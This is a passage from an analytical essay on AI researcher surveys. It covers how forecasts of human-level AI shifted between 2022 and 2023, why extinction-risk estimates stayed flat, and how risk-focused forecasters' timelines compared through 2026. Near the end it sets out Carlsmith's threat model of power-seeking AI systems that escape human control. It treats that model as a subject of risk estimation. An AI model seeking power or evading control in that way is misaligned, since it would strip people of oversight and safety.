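Each survey drew a new sample, so a different mix of people could have produced some of the change. The most obvious difference in 2023 was the addition of four venues, which had very little effect. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Grace and colleagues compared them with the other participants and found that the two groups' 50% dates differed by a quarter of a year for HLMI and 6.3 years for FAOL. For most tasks, the difference was under half a year. The other participants made up 42% of the sample, so adding them could have shifted the HLMI date by about a tenth of a year and the FAOL date by less than three years.

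An influx of newcomers to the field probably doesn't explain the shift. Time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts, but that comparison covers only 208 people in four groups, so it could easily miss a difference of several years. A rough calculation gives better evidence. Suppose a third of the 2023 respondents had replaced people with older views, and everyone else's forecasts had stayed the same. To bring the average 13 years closer, the new people would have had to expect HLMI almost 40 years sooner than the people they replaced, which is more than the entire wait of about 37 years forecast in 2022. If half of the respondents were new, the difference would still have to be 26 years.

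A change in where respondents studied could not explain the full 13-year shift either. In 2023, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Even a switch from a sample with no such respondents to one made up entirely of them would therefore account for less than 13 years, and the real change in the mix must have been far smaller.

The effects of some differences between the surveys are harder to quantify. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, when the team offered everyone $50. The team also replaced answers of "never" with the largest number any other respondent had given in 2022, but with 100 million years in 2023. That change would badly distort a comparison of plain averages, but it hardly affects the trimmed averages or the fitted curves, because a very distant date and an even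 more distant one both leave the probability for this century at about zero. If anything, the new rule would have made the 2023 forecasts later.

The year of constant news about AI may also have changed who was willing to answer. But this could explain the 13-year shift only if the news had drawn in very many people with far shorter timelines or put off very many with long ones. It is much more likely that many researchers revised their forecasts.

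### Other ways of fitting and averaging

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers using different methods to test how much the analysts' choices affected the results.

Adamczewski criticizes both the gamma curves and the usual method of fitting them. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through all three of a respondent's answers. When the answers don't suit a gamma curve, the method often matches two of them and leaves out the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which is wrong by a factor of 777 in terms of odds. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He tried a different measure of error, which penalizes mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

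Neither made much difference to the aggregate, so problems with the gamma curves do not explain the 2047 date. Most of the individual fits were already acceptable, and the errors in the bad ones seem to cancel out in the average, though Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

The forecast also depends on whether one takes the mean or the median of everyone's probabilities for a given year. The median curve starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher, so it concentrates the forecast in a narrower span of years. The effect is greatest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents puts the probability of FAOL close to 0% and another puts it close to 100%, so the mean falls in between, where few respondents' estimates lie.

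Adamczewski uses the median, but he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He is somewhat more confident about combining HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, on the grounds that they are two descriptions of nearly the same event. With the median, the flexible curves and equal weight for the two questions, he gets the dates in the last row:

| Method, applied to the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
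|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's 50% date is 26 years later than the familiar HLMI date of 2047, a gap twice as large as the 13-year change in HLMI between the two surveys. The gap matters because most people have probably seen only the 2047 figure. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates.

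However, if respondents do read FAOL as a question about robots, or about what employers will adopt, combining the two questions produces a forecast that doesn't correspond to any particular event.

Researchers' forecasts also vary more than a single date can show. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, the middle half of respondents give anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Some of that spread comes from the wording of the questions rather than real disagreement. Researchers themselves don't seem to see a wide split. Of the 671 who compared their own view of HLMI's timing with the typical AI researcher's, only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot".

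Adamczewski applied his methods only to the 2023 answers, so his dates show how much the 2023 estimate depends on the analysis, but not how much the change since 2022 does. That change could also depend on it a good deal. In the example of Ada, Ben and Carl, the median curve is Ben's, so when Ben halves his wait, the median date moves by 20 years and the mean date by ten. If Carl had halved his wait instead, from 200 years to 100, the mean date would have moved by nearly five years and the median date would not have moved. The 2022 data and Adamczewski's code are public, so rerunning the comparison with medians would be straightforward. Until someone does, the trimmed averages of the raw answers are the best check on the 13-year change, since they don't depend on the curves or how they are combined.

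## October 2023: estimates of extinction risk do not rise

Researchers surveyed in October 2023 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but they did not think it more likely to end in disaster. AI Impacts asked researchers three questions about catastrophe in both years. Answers to two hardly changed, and answers to the third became less pessimistic. The figures come from Grace and colleagues. In the table, "extinction" includes similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

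| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from future AI advances: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction from future AI advances: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Number of answers | 149 | 1,321 |
| Extinction from failure to control AI: median | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction from failure to control AI: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Number of answers | 162 | 661 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI: median | 5% | 5% |
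| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI: mean | 14% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI: share giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Number of answers | 559 | 2,704 |

The field doesn't seem to have split, with some people growing alarmed and others relaxing, while the average stayed flat. A split would have spread the answers out, but the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points in both years on the first extinction question and 29 points in both years on the second.

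### What the small 2022 samples can rule out

Only 149 and 162 people answered the extinction questions in 2022, so the comparison could miss a modest rise. The standard error of a difference between two averages is

√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers in each year and *n* is the number of answers. For the first question, the standard deviations were 22.1 and 23 points, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 points. The measured change of +0.5 points therefore has a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +4. For the question about failure to control AI, the change of −1.1 points has an interval from about −6 to +3.

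Each respondent saw only one of these questions, so the two comparisons are independent. Pooling them gives a change of about −0.2 points, with an interval from −3 to +3. A rise of two points could easily have gone unnoticed, but a rise of five points is very unlikely. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 2022 survey, so later surveys can't reduce it.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from the 27% of 2022 respondents who did not finish the survey. If those who left were less worried than those who stayed, and would have given an average of 8% on the first extinction question, the true 2022 average would have been about 13.6%, and the flat result would become a rise of more than two points. There is no evidence that the people who left were less worried, but a bias of this kind could hide a small increase.

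### The answer that fell

The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% probability fell by ten points, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. Based on 559 answers in the earlier survey and 2,704 in the later one, the uncertainty interval for the drop is roughly five to fifteen points.

It is less clear that researchers had become less worried. The mean in 2016 was also 9%, which makes 2022 look like the unusual year. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, pointed out that the share of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance had tripled from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Their answers contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the 2022 mean. If this group had shrunk back to 3% of respondents in 2023, and people who answered around 5% had replaced the rest, that would explain more than half of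 the fall from 14% to 9%.

Respondents in 2023 expected less extreme futures in general. The mean probability fell for the worst category and also slipped for "extremely good", from 24% to 23%. It rose by three percentage points each for "on balance good" and "more or less neutral", and by one for "on balance bad".

The order of the questions may explain why this answer fell when the extinction answers didn't. In 2023 AI Impacts added a set of questions about eleven worrying scenarios, such as misinformation and worsening inequality, and gave it to about half the respondents. According to AI Impacts, these people saw the scenarios before any question mentioned extinction. Somebody who has just rated a list of moderately bad futures may well put more probability on "on balance bad" and less on "extremely bad". This is a guess, but anyone could check it by comparing the two halves, since AI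 Impacts chose at random who saw the scenarios and the anonymized answers are public.

### Safety research, intelligence explosions and everyday harms

Researchers might have grown more worried without raising their probability estimates. The survey's most direct check on this is a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. Grace and colleagues report that the share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 (167 answers) to 68% in 2022 (263 answers) and was 70% in 2023 (1,329 answers).

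The baseline for this question had changed, however, because governments and companies were paying more attention to AI safety in October 2023 than in the summer of 2022. A researcher who wanted "more" both times may have wanted a higher absolute level the second time. The steady 70% is therefore compatible with some growth in concern, but it isn't evidence of it.

Views on Russell's argument about slightly wrong objectives also changed little. In 2022, 58% of respondents said it described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and in 2023 54% did. But the share who called it one of the most important fell from 21% to 13%. In both years, 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI.

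Researchers were also skeptical of other people's fears. In 2022, 59% said concerns about future risks from AI were "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 55% in 2023. Some of these respondents must also have given extinction a probability of 5% or more, which is consistent if they thought the public was worried about the wrong things.

Answers about an intelligence explosion were the most stable. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up its own improvement, and technological progress will become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was "about an even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. In all three years, the median estimate of the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed up global technological progress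 was 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty.

Of the 1,345 people who rated the eleven scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years. 
The same was true of 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. AI Impacts first asked about these scenarios in 2023, so the answers cannot show whether concern had grown. Respondents may also have rated a scenario as concerning because they thought it was likely or because they thought it would be terrible, and the ratings do not separate the two.

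### Why concern seemed to rise

News coverage in 2023 suggested that AI researchers were becoming more frightened. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would not have covered all AI research or products already on the market. More than 50,000 people signed within two months, including Yoshua Bengio, whose research institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*.

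A shorter statement, one sentence long, followed on 30 May. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

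Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on neural networks, and both had publicly changed their minds. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In other interviews he said he had also changed his mind because he had come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains. GPT-4 knew far more than any one person despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and many copies of a model can share what each one learns.

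Bengio gave a similar explanation. He had expected human-level AI to take at least decades, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he thought it might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. Nobody yet knew how to make sure such a system would do what its designers intended, and he feared that competition between companies and countries would leave too little time to find out.

Both men changed their minds, and their reasons deserve attention because they understand the technology so well, but they are only two people. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, had seen the same systems and publicly dismissed the danger. Bengio was one of thousands of respondents to the 2023 survey. If one person in a sample of 1,321 raises their estimate from 5% to 50%, the mean rises by 0.03 percentage points.

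### What a list of signatories can show

An open letter lists the people who signed it, but not how many saw it and declined. AI Impacts started its 2023 survey with a list of about 21,800 researchers. Even if all of Roose's 350 signatories had been on that list, they would have made up less than 2% of it.

The letters could also have gathered their signatures without many people changing their minds. In the summer of 2022, 48% of respondents already gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If they were typical of the 21,800, more than 10,000 researchers held that view before ChatGPT existed. That is many times the number who signed the May statement, so its organizers could have found all their signatories among people whose opinions had not changed. The statement also contains no probability, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably endorse it.

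People may instead have become more willing to speak publicly about AI risk. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble to the May statement, which says that severe risks from AI are difficult to raise in public and that the short statement is meant to overcome this obstacle. Signatures gathered this way are evidence that a view has become easier to express, but much weaker evidence that it has become more common.

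The March letter does not reliably show what even its signatories believed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Hardly any had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong, and another signatory had not read all of it.

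They signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. They told Struckman and Kupiec they were worried about misinformation, job losses, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few firms. In a shorter account for Communications of the ACM, the two researchers wrote that many interviewees were not mainly concerned about existential risk. ESPAI respondents also rated misinformation the most worrying of the eleven scenarios.

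The 37 who replied are a small, self-selected group, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge, and people with mixed feelings may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The interviews can't be used to estimate what share of 50,000 signatories feared extinction, but they do show that people signed with very different beliefs, including outright disagreement with the text.

In October 2023, seven months after the letter, AI Impacts also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (38%) than slower progress (30% chose "somewhat slower" and 5% "much slower"). This is a rough measure of how the wider field felt about slowing down, and because the question was new, it can't show how opinion had changed since the letter.

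Some of the alarm in the press in 2023 also drew on AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which researchers had answered months before ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the survey. Nine date from 2023, and five of those appeared in *The New York Times*. Readers who learned that spring how worried AI researchers were, alongside news of ChatGPT and the March letter, could easily have taken the survey's figures for a reaction to these events.

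### Why nearer dates need not raise the odds

Hinton and Bengio moved their dates closer and became more worried. The survey respondents moved their dates closer too, and their odds of extinction stayed where they were. This may look like a failure to think things through, but the two answers can fit together. In its simplest form, the risk over a period of *T* years is

*R*(*T*) = *F*(*T*) × *q*

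where *F*(*T*) is the chance that HLMI arrives within the period, and *q* is the chance that it causes a disaster if it does. The formula leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI, and it assumes that any disaster follows soon after HLMI arrives.

The survey forecasts give rough values for *F*. The 2023 curve reaches 20% after 8 years, 50% after 24 and 80% after 87. Fewer points were published for 2022, so suppose that year's curve had the same shape but was stretched to reach 50% after 37 years. The stretched curve reaches 10% after about six years, close to the seven that respondents gave. Let *q* be 10% in both years.

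| Period | Chance of HLMI, 2022 forecast | Chance of HLMI, 2023 forecast | Total risk, 2022 | Total risk, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 73% | 82% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| 20 years | 31% | 44% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

Over a century, the nearer date adds less than one percentage point to the extinction risk, because HLMI was already likely to arrive within that time under the old forecast. A respondent who gives round numbers would probably give the same answer both times. Slightly more optimism would also cancel the increase, since lowering *q* from 10% to 8.9% is enough.

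Over 20 years, the same change in timing raises the risk by about two fifths, and *q* would have to fall to 7% to cancel that increase. Someone who cares mostly about the next two decades, perhaps because that is how long there is to prepare, has good reason to be more alarmed by the 2023 forecast than the 2022 one.

None of the questions AI Impacts asked in both years covers a period this short. Respondents to the "extremely bad" question are told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so it measures something close to *q*, regardless of timing. The two extinction questions have no deadline, so *F* is the chance that HLMI ever arrives, which hardly depends on whether the 50% date is 2047 or 2060.

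Only the 100-year version, new in 2023, has a deadline. Its 655 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, not far below the mean of 16.2% for the version with no deadline. The formula predicts about this small a gap if HLMI is very likely to arrive within a century, although respondents may have largely ignored the deadline. Because the repeated questions have no deadline, a researcher could have given the same answers to them each time while coming to believe that the risk over the next 20 years was much higher.

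The weak point in this argument is its assumption that *q* stays the same. If HLMI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so *q* should arguably rise. This was a large part of Bengio's worry. A higher *q* would increase the risk over any period. If *q* went from 10% to 15%, the 100-year risk on the 2023 forecast would be 12.3% instead of 8.2%.

The respondents as a group don't seem to have reasoned this way. Their median for *q*, as measured by the "extremely bad" question, stayed at 5%, and their mean fell. Some may have thought the control problem looked easier now that chatbots could follow instructions in plain English, or that the new attention from governments would help. Most may also have answered the timing and risk questions separately, without considering what one implied for the other. AI Impacts did not ask for reasons, so we can't distinguish between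 these possibilities from the survey.

The survey's values for *q* reveal little about near-term risk, because the formula gives opposite trends for the mean and the median. Using the mean, which fell from 14% to 9%, the implied 20-year risk falls from 4.3% to 4.0%. Using the median, which was 5% in both years, it rises from 1.6% to 2.2%. These figures are also rough, because multiplying two group averages gives the wrong answer if the people who expect HLMI soonest are also the most worried about it. Asking directly about extinction within 20 years in both surveys would have avoided the problem.

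## What risk-focused forecasters believed over the same years, and how much of the gap closed

Between mid-2022 and late 2023, machine learning researchers moved their expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier. Three of the best-documented forecasters in the risk-focused communities also moved their dates earlier over the same period, by 2, 4 and 12 years, so the gap in years shrank. But all three had already made large revisions before ChatGPT, while the researchers' date did not change, so the gap in late 2023 was no smaller than in 2020 or 2021.

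The risk-focused communities have no equivalent of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Most of the evidence comes from individuals' dated forecasts, public forecasting sites and a few one-off surveys.

### Ajeya Cotra's model and her revision

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a long report on when "transformative AI" might arrive. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, meaning that it would make economic growth ten times faster. An economy that now doubles in about 25 years would then double in two and a half. AI could have this effect before it meets the stricter standard for HLMI.

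Her model estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, and when somebody could afford it. The computation needed, *C*, is roughly

*C* = computation per second of running the system × number of training examples × seconds per example

Cotra based the size of the system on estimates of the human brain's computation, and the number of examples on how language models improve with scale. The seconds per example, which she called the horizon length, are how long a system works on a task before it gets feedback. This is under a second for balancing a broom and can be months for running a company. Her median estimate in 2020 was several hours. Three hours is about 10,000 seconds, so *C* would be about 10,000 times smaller if one-second examples were enough.

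Transformative AI then becomes affordable in the first year when

spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms ≥ *C*

In mid-2020, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050, which was close to her overall view. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved that date to 2040. The date by which she saw a 10% chance moved from about 2032 to 2026, and the date for a 60% chance moved from about 2064 to 2050.

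The first reason she gave was that, by 2022, she thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting speed-up would soon lead to the remaining capabilities. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can. If AI made the field ten times faster, ten years of remaining work would take one. She also came to think that a system could learn this research from short examples, which reduces *C*, and she noted that scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Against these reasons, she was surprised that language models had produced so few useful commercial products.

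So part of the ten-year revision reflects a change in what Cotra was forecasting, and all of it came before ChatGPT.

Cotra's next dated forecast came in *AI Timelines*, a late 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and colleagues about when AI would be able to replace people in 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Her median was 13 years, or about 2036. This milestone is close to the one she had in mind in 2020 and harder to reach than the one she used in 2022, so the four years between 2040 and 2036 probably understate how much her timelines had shortened.

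Of the other two participants, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four years, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch said 40. Erdil gave a 50% chance that models like Cotra's captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would roughly agree with her date. If they didn't, he saw no other clear path to such systems and expected a much longer wait. His answer of about 2063 was 16 years later than the researchers' date for HLMI, even though HLMI also includes physical work. The organizer had invited these three because they disagreed, so their spread is probably wider than usual. But each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, so it is hard to argue that Erdil's late date came from not having heard the arguments.

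### Two forecasters with longer records

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, with Eli Lifland and others. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group now defines AGI as "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is demanding, but it excludes physical work and does not require AI to be cheaper than people.

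| Median date | 2020–21 | Mid-2022 | Late 2023 | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2050 | 2040 | 2036 | | |
| Lifland | 2060 | 2050 | 2038 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | 2050 | 2029 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |

The older entries are approximate. The group inferred Kokotajlo's 2050 date from his early-2020 forecast, which gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. Lifland's 2060 date was for transformative AI, and his late-2023 figure is from January 2024.

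Kokotajlo made his largest revision well before ChatGPT. In 2018, his median for AGI was around 2070. By November 2020, a few months after the release of GPT-3, he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. That is a different event from AGI but suggests a similar timescale.

Lifland has given reasons for most of his changes. In July 2022 he moved from 2060 to 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one of math problems and one of exam questions. He probably moved to 2038 because progress, including GPT-4, was faster than he expected and because he had thought further about Cotra's revision. By mid-2024 he was at 2035, which he thinks was partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had adjusted his forecast to offset this influence, reasoning that people drawn to AI and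 AI safety tend to expect AI soon.

These three records are not independent. Lifland took account of Cotra's views, and in early 2025 Kokotajlo added a year to his timeline because of an argument Lifland had helped develop.

### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has a larger crowd of forecasters. Its two best-known questions on general AI opened in 2020. The weaker one requires a single system that can pass a short list of tests, including a form of Turing test, school exam questions and an old video game. The stronger one has harder tests and adds robotics, such as assembling a complicated model car. Neither requires AI to do every task or to work more cheaply than a person, so both standards are easier to meet than HLMI.

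According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, estimates based on thresholds like these, including those with a robotics requirement, fell from 50 years away to five by 2025. That is a far larger change than in ESPAI. But the review gives only the first and last estimates, so we can't tell from it how much of the fall came before ChatGPT. The group of people forecasting on the site also changes from year to year.

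The choice of milestone can easily shift a forecast by a decade or two. Lifland put weakly general AI at 2041 in a 2020 Metaculus forecast, and a year later put transformative AI at 2060. Some of the gap between the Metaculus dates and the researchers' HLMI date must therefore come from differences between the questions, not between the forecasters.

### The gap in timelines before and after ChatGPT

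The next table shows the researchers' 50% date for HLMI minus each forecaster's date. The researchers' date was 2060 in mid-2022 and 2047 in late 2023. The table also uses 2060 for 2020–21, because the ESPAI date barely changed between 2016, when it was 2061, and 2022. The number in brackets is the researchers' wait divided by the forecaster's wait, so (2.0) means the researchers expected to wait twice as long.

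| Gap between researchers and | 2020–21 | Mid-2022 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10 years (1.3) | 20 years (2.1) | 11 years (1.8) |
| Lifland | 0 years (1.0) | 10 years (1.3) | 9 years (1.7) |
| Kokotajlo | 10 years (1.3) | 31 years (5.3) | 20 years (6.0) |

Measured in years, the gap between the researchers' timelines and those of Cotra and Kokotajlo narrowed considerably after mid-2022. The gap with Lifland stayed about the same because his timelines and the researchers' moved earlier by almost the same amount. A one-year difference is uninformative here, because Cotra wrote that her own numbers would have been meaningfully different on another day.

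When the gap is measured in years, it almost has to narrow for someone like Kokotajlo. In mid-2022 he expected AGI in about seven years, so he could not have matched a 13-year revision without putting AGI in the past. The ratios avoid this problem, and they show no common trend. By this measure, the gap narrowed a little for Cotra and widened for Lifland. Kokotajlo's ratio also rose, but it would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind, because the time between the surveys was a much larger share of his wait than of the researchers'. Overall, both sides appear to have cut their remaining wait by broadly similar proportions.

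Between 2020–21 and mid-2022, all three forecasters moved their timelines earlier by a decade or more while the researchers' stayed the same, so the gap widened. After ChatGPT, the researchers moved theirs earlier by about as much as Cotra and Lifland had before it. By late 2023, the gap with Cotra was back to roughly its 2020–21 size, but the gaps with Lifland and Kokotajlo were still wider than they had been then. This looks more like the researchers following the forecasters a few years later than the two groups converging.

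That somewhat supports the information explanation, since the risk-focused forecasters seem to have reacted to GPT-3 and rising benchmark scores when most researchers did not. But it doesn't explain why researchers who also knew about GPT-3 inferred less from it.

Defining human-level AI as full automation of labor (FAOL) would give a different answer. The researchers' date for FAOL moved 48 years closer, a shift that no forecaster who already expected AGI by 2050 could have matched. Measured from that date, the gap with all three narrowed by 36 to 46 years, but most of the remaining gaps were still several times larger than those for HLMI.

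Mismatched definitions inflate every gap in the table, because the three forecasters were mostly predicting cognitive work only. A mismatch of constant size would not affect how much the gaps changed over time, but Cotra's milestone became easier in 2022 and harder again in 2023. This makes the mid-2022 gap with her look too large and exaggerates the narrowing that followed.

The choice of forecasters matters at least as much. These three have usable records because they care enough about timelines to keep publishing them, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to do that. Replacing Kokotajlo with Erdil would turn the 20-year gap in late 2023 into a 16-year gap in the opposite direction.

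One survey, the 2025 AI Digest survey analyzed by Epoch AI, does use the HLMI definition. It collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. Of these, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The 2030 date is 17 years earlier than the ESPAI date of 2047, but the fairer comparison is with the raw answers that ESPAI respondents gave in years. Their median was a 20-year wait, or 2043, which makes the gap 13 years.

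With the same definition and similar arithmetic, a large gap remained after the researchers revised their estimates. The AI Digest respondents answered more than a year after the ESPAI respondents, which may explain some of it. They had also chosen to follow a newsletter about AI forecasts. Nobody surveyed the same group in 2022, so the survey measures the size of the gap but can't show whether it had narrowed or widened.

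### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

In 2025 the risk-focused side briefly moved the other way. That April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) set out a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the forecasters' single most likely year, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late possibilities. Many readers still took the scenario as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one co-author gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and the others' as the late 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the ways things could go.

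By December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. Other forecasters' dates shifted in a similar way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares dated forecasts from about a dozen people and from Metaculus. Most of these forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Over the rest of 2025, only one person's forecast moved earlier, while those of several others and the Metaculus crowd moved later. Everyone who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier again.

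The AI Futures Project's forecasts turned toward earlier dates as AI coding systems improved. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier and made them conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

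The largest change came in November. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

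Not everyone who accepted METR's findings revised their timelines this much. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents an economist's objection that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt that this speedup will soon make AI an expert in everything else. They think that will require data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect, so they can accept METR's numbers and still expect AGI to arrive late. More evidence of the same kind would then widen the gap between the two sides, because only one has reason to revise its forecast.

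The table of gaps can't soundly be extended to 2026, because the researchers' dates are for HLMI, while the forecasters' newest dates are for TED-AI and assume no slowdown. The closest comparison uses the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes both experts and superforecasters. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

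Apart from the cost limit, this bar looks lower than TED-AI, yet the panel's date was 15 years later than Lifland's January forecast and 19 years later than Kokotajlo's. The panel is not a sample of conference authors, so these figures don't continue the ESPAI series, but they make it unlikely that informed opinion as a whole had converged on the AI Futures Project's dates by the spring. The group's dates have since moved earlier.

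### The gap in risk estimates

The researchers' median answers to the extinction questions were 5% and 10% in both 2022 and 2023, so the gap in risk estimates could have narrowed only if the risk-focused communities had become less worried.

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey is the best one of risk-focused forecasters' views before ChatGPT. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of a drastically worse future was 20% because of too little technical safety research, and 30% because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

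Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. By 2070, it becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically in the world (65%). There are strong incentives to build them (80%). It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%). Some of them do seek power, causing at least a trillion dollars of damage (65%). This escalates until humanity has lost control (40%), and that loss is an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the six gives

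0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Like Cotra's revision, this came before ChatGPT. Shorter timelines alone cannot explain the increase, because only the 65% depends directly on timing, and raising it to 100% would bring the total to just 8%. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later steps.

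The table compares these estimates with answers to the most similar ESPAI questions, in both percentage points and odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Odds are useful because 5% versus 20% is a much larger disagreement than 45% versus 60%, although both gaps are 15 percentage points.

| Risk-focused estimate | Researchers, 2022 | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | Researchers, 2023 |
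|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, too little safety research: 20% | Extinction from AI: 5% | 15 | 4.8 | 5% |
| Bensinger, AI not doing what was intended: 30% | Failure to control AI: 10% | 20 | 3.9 | 10% |
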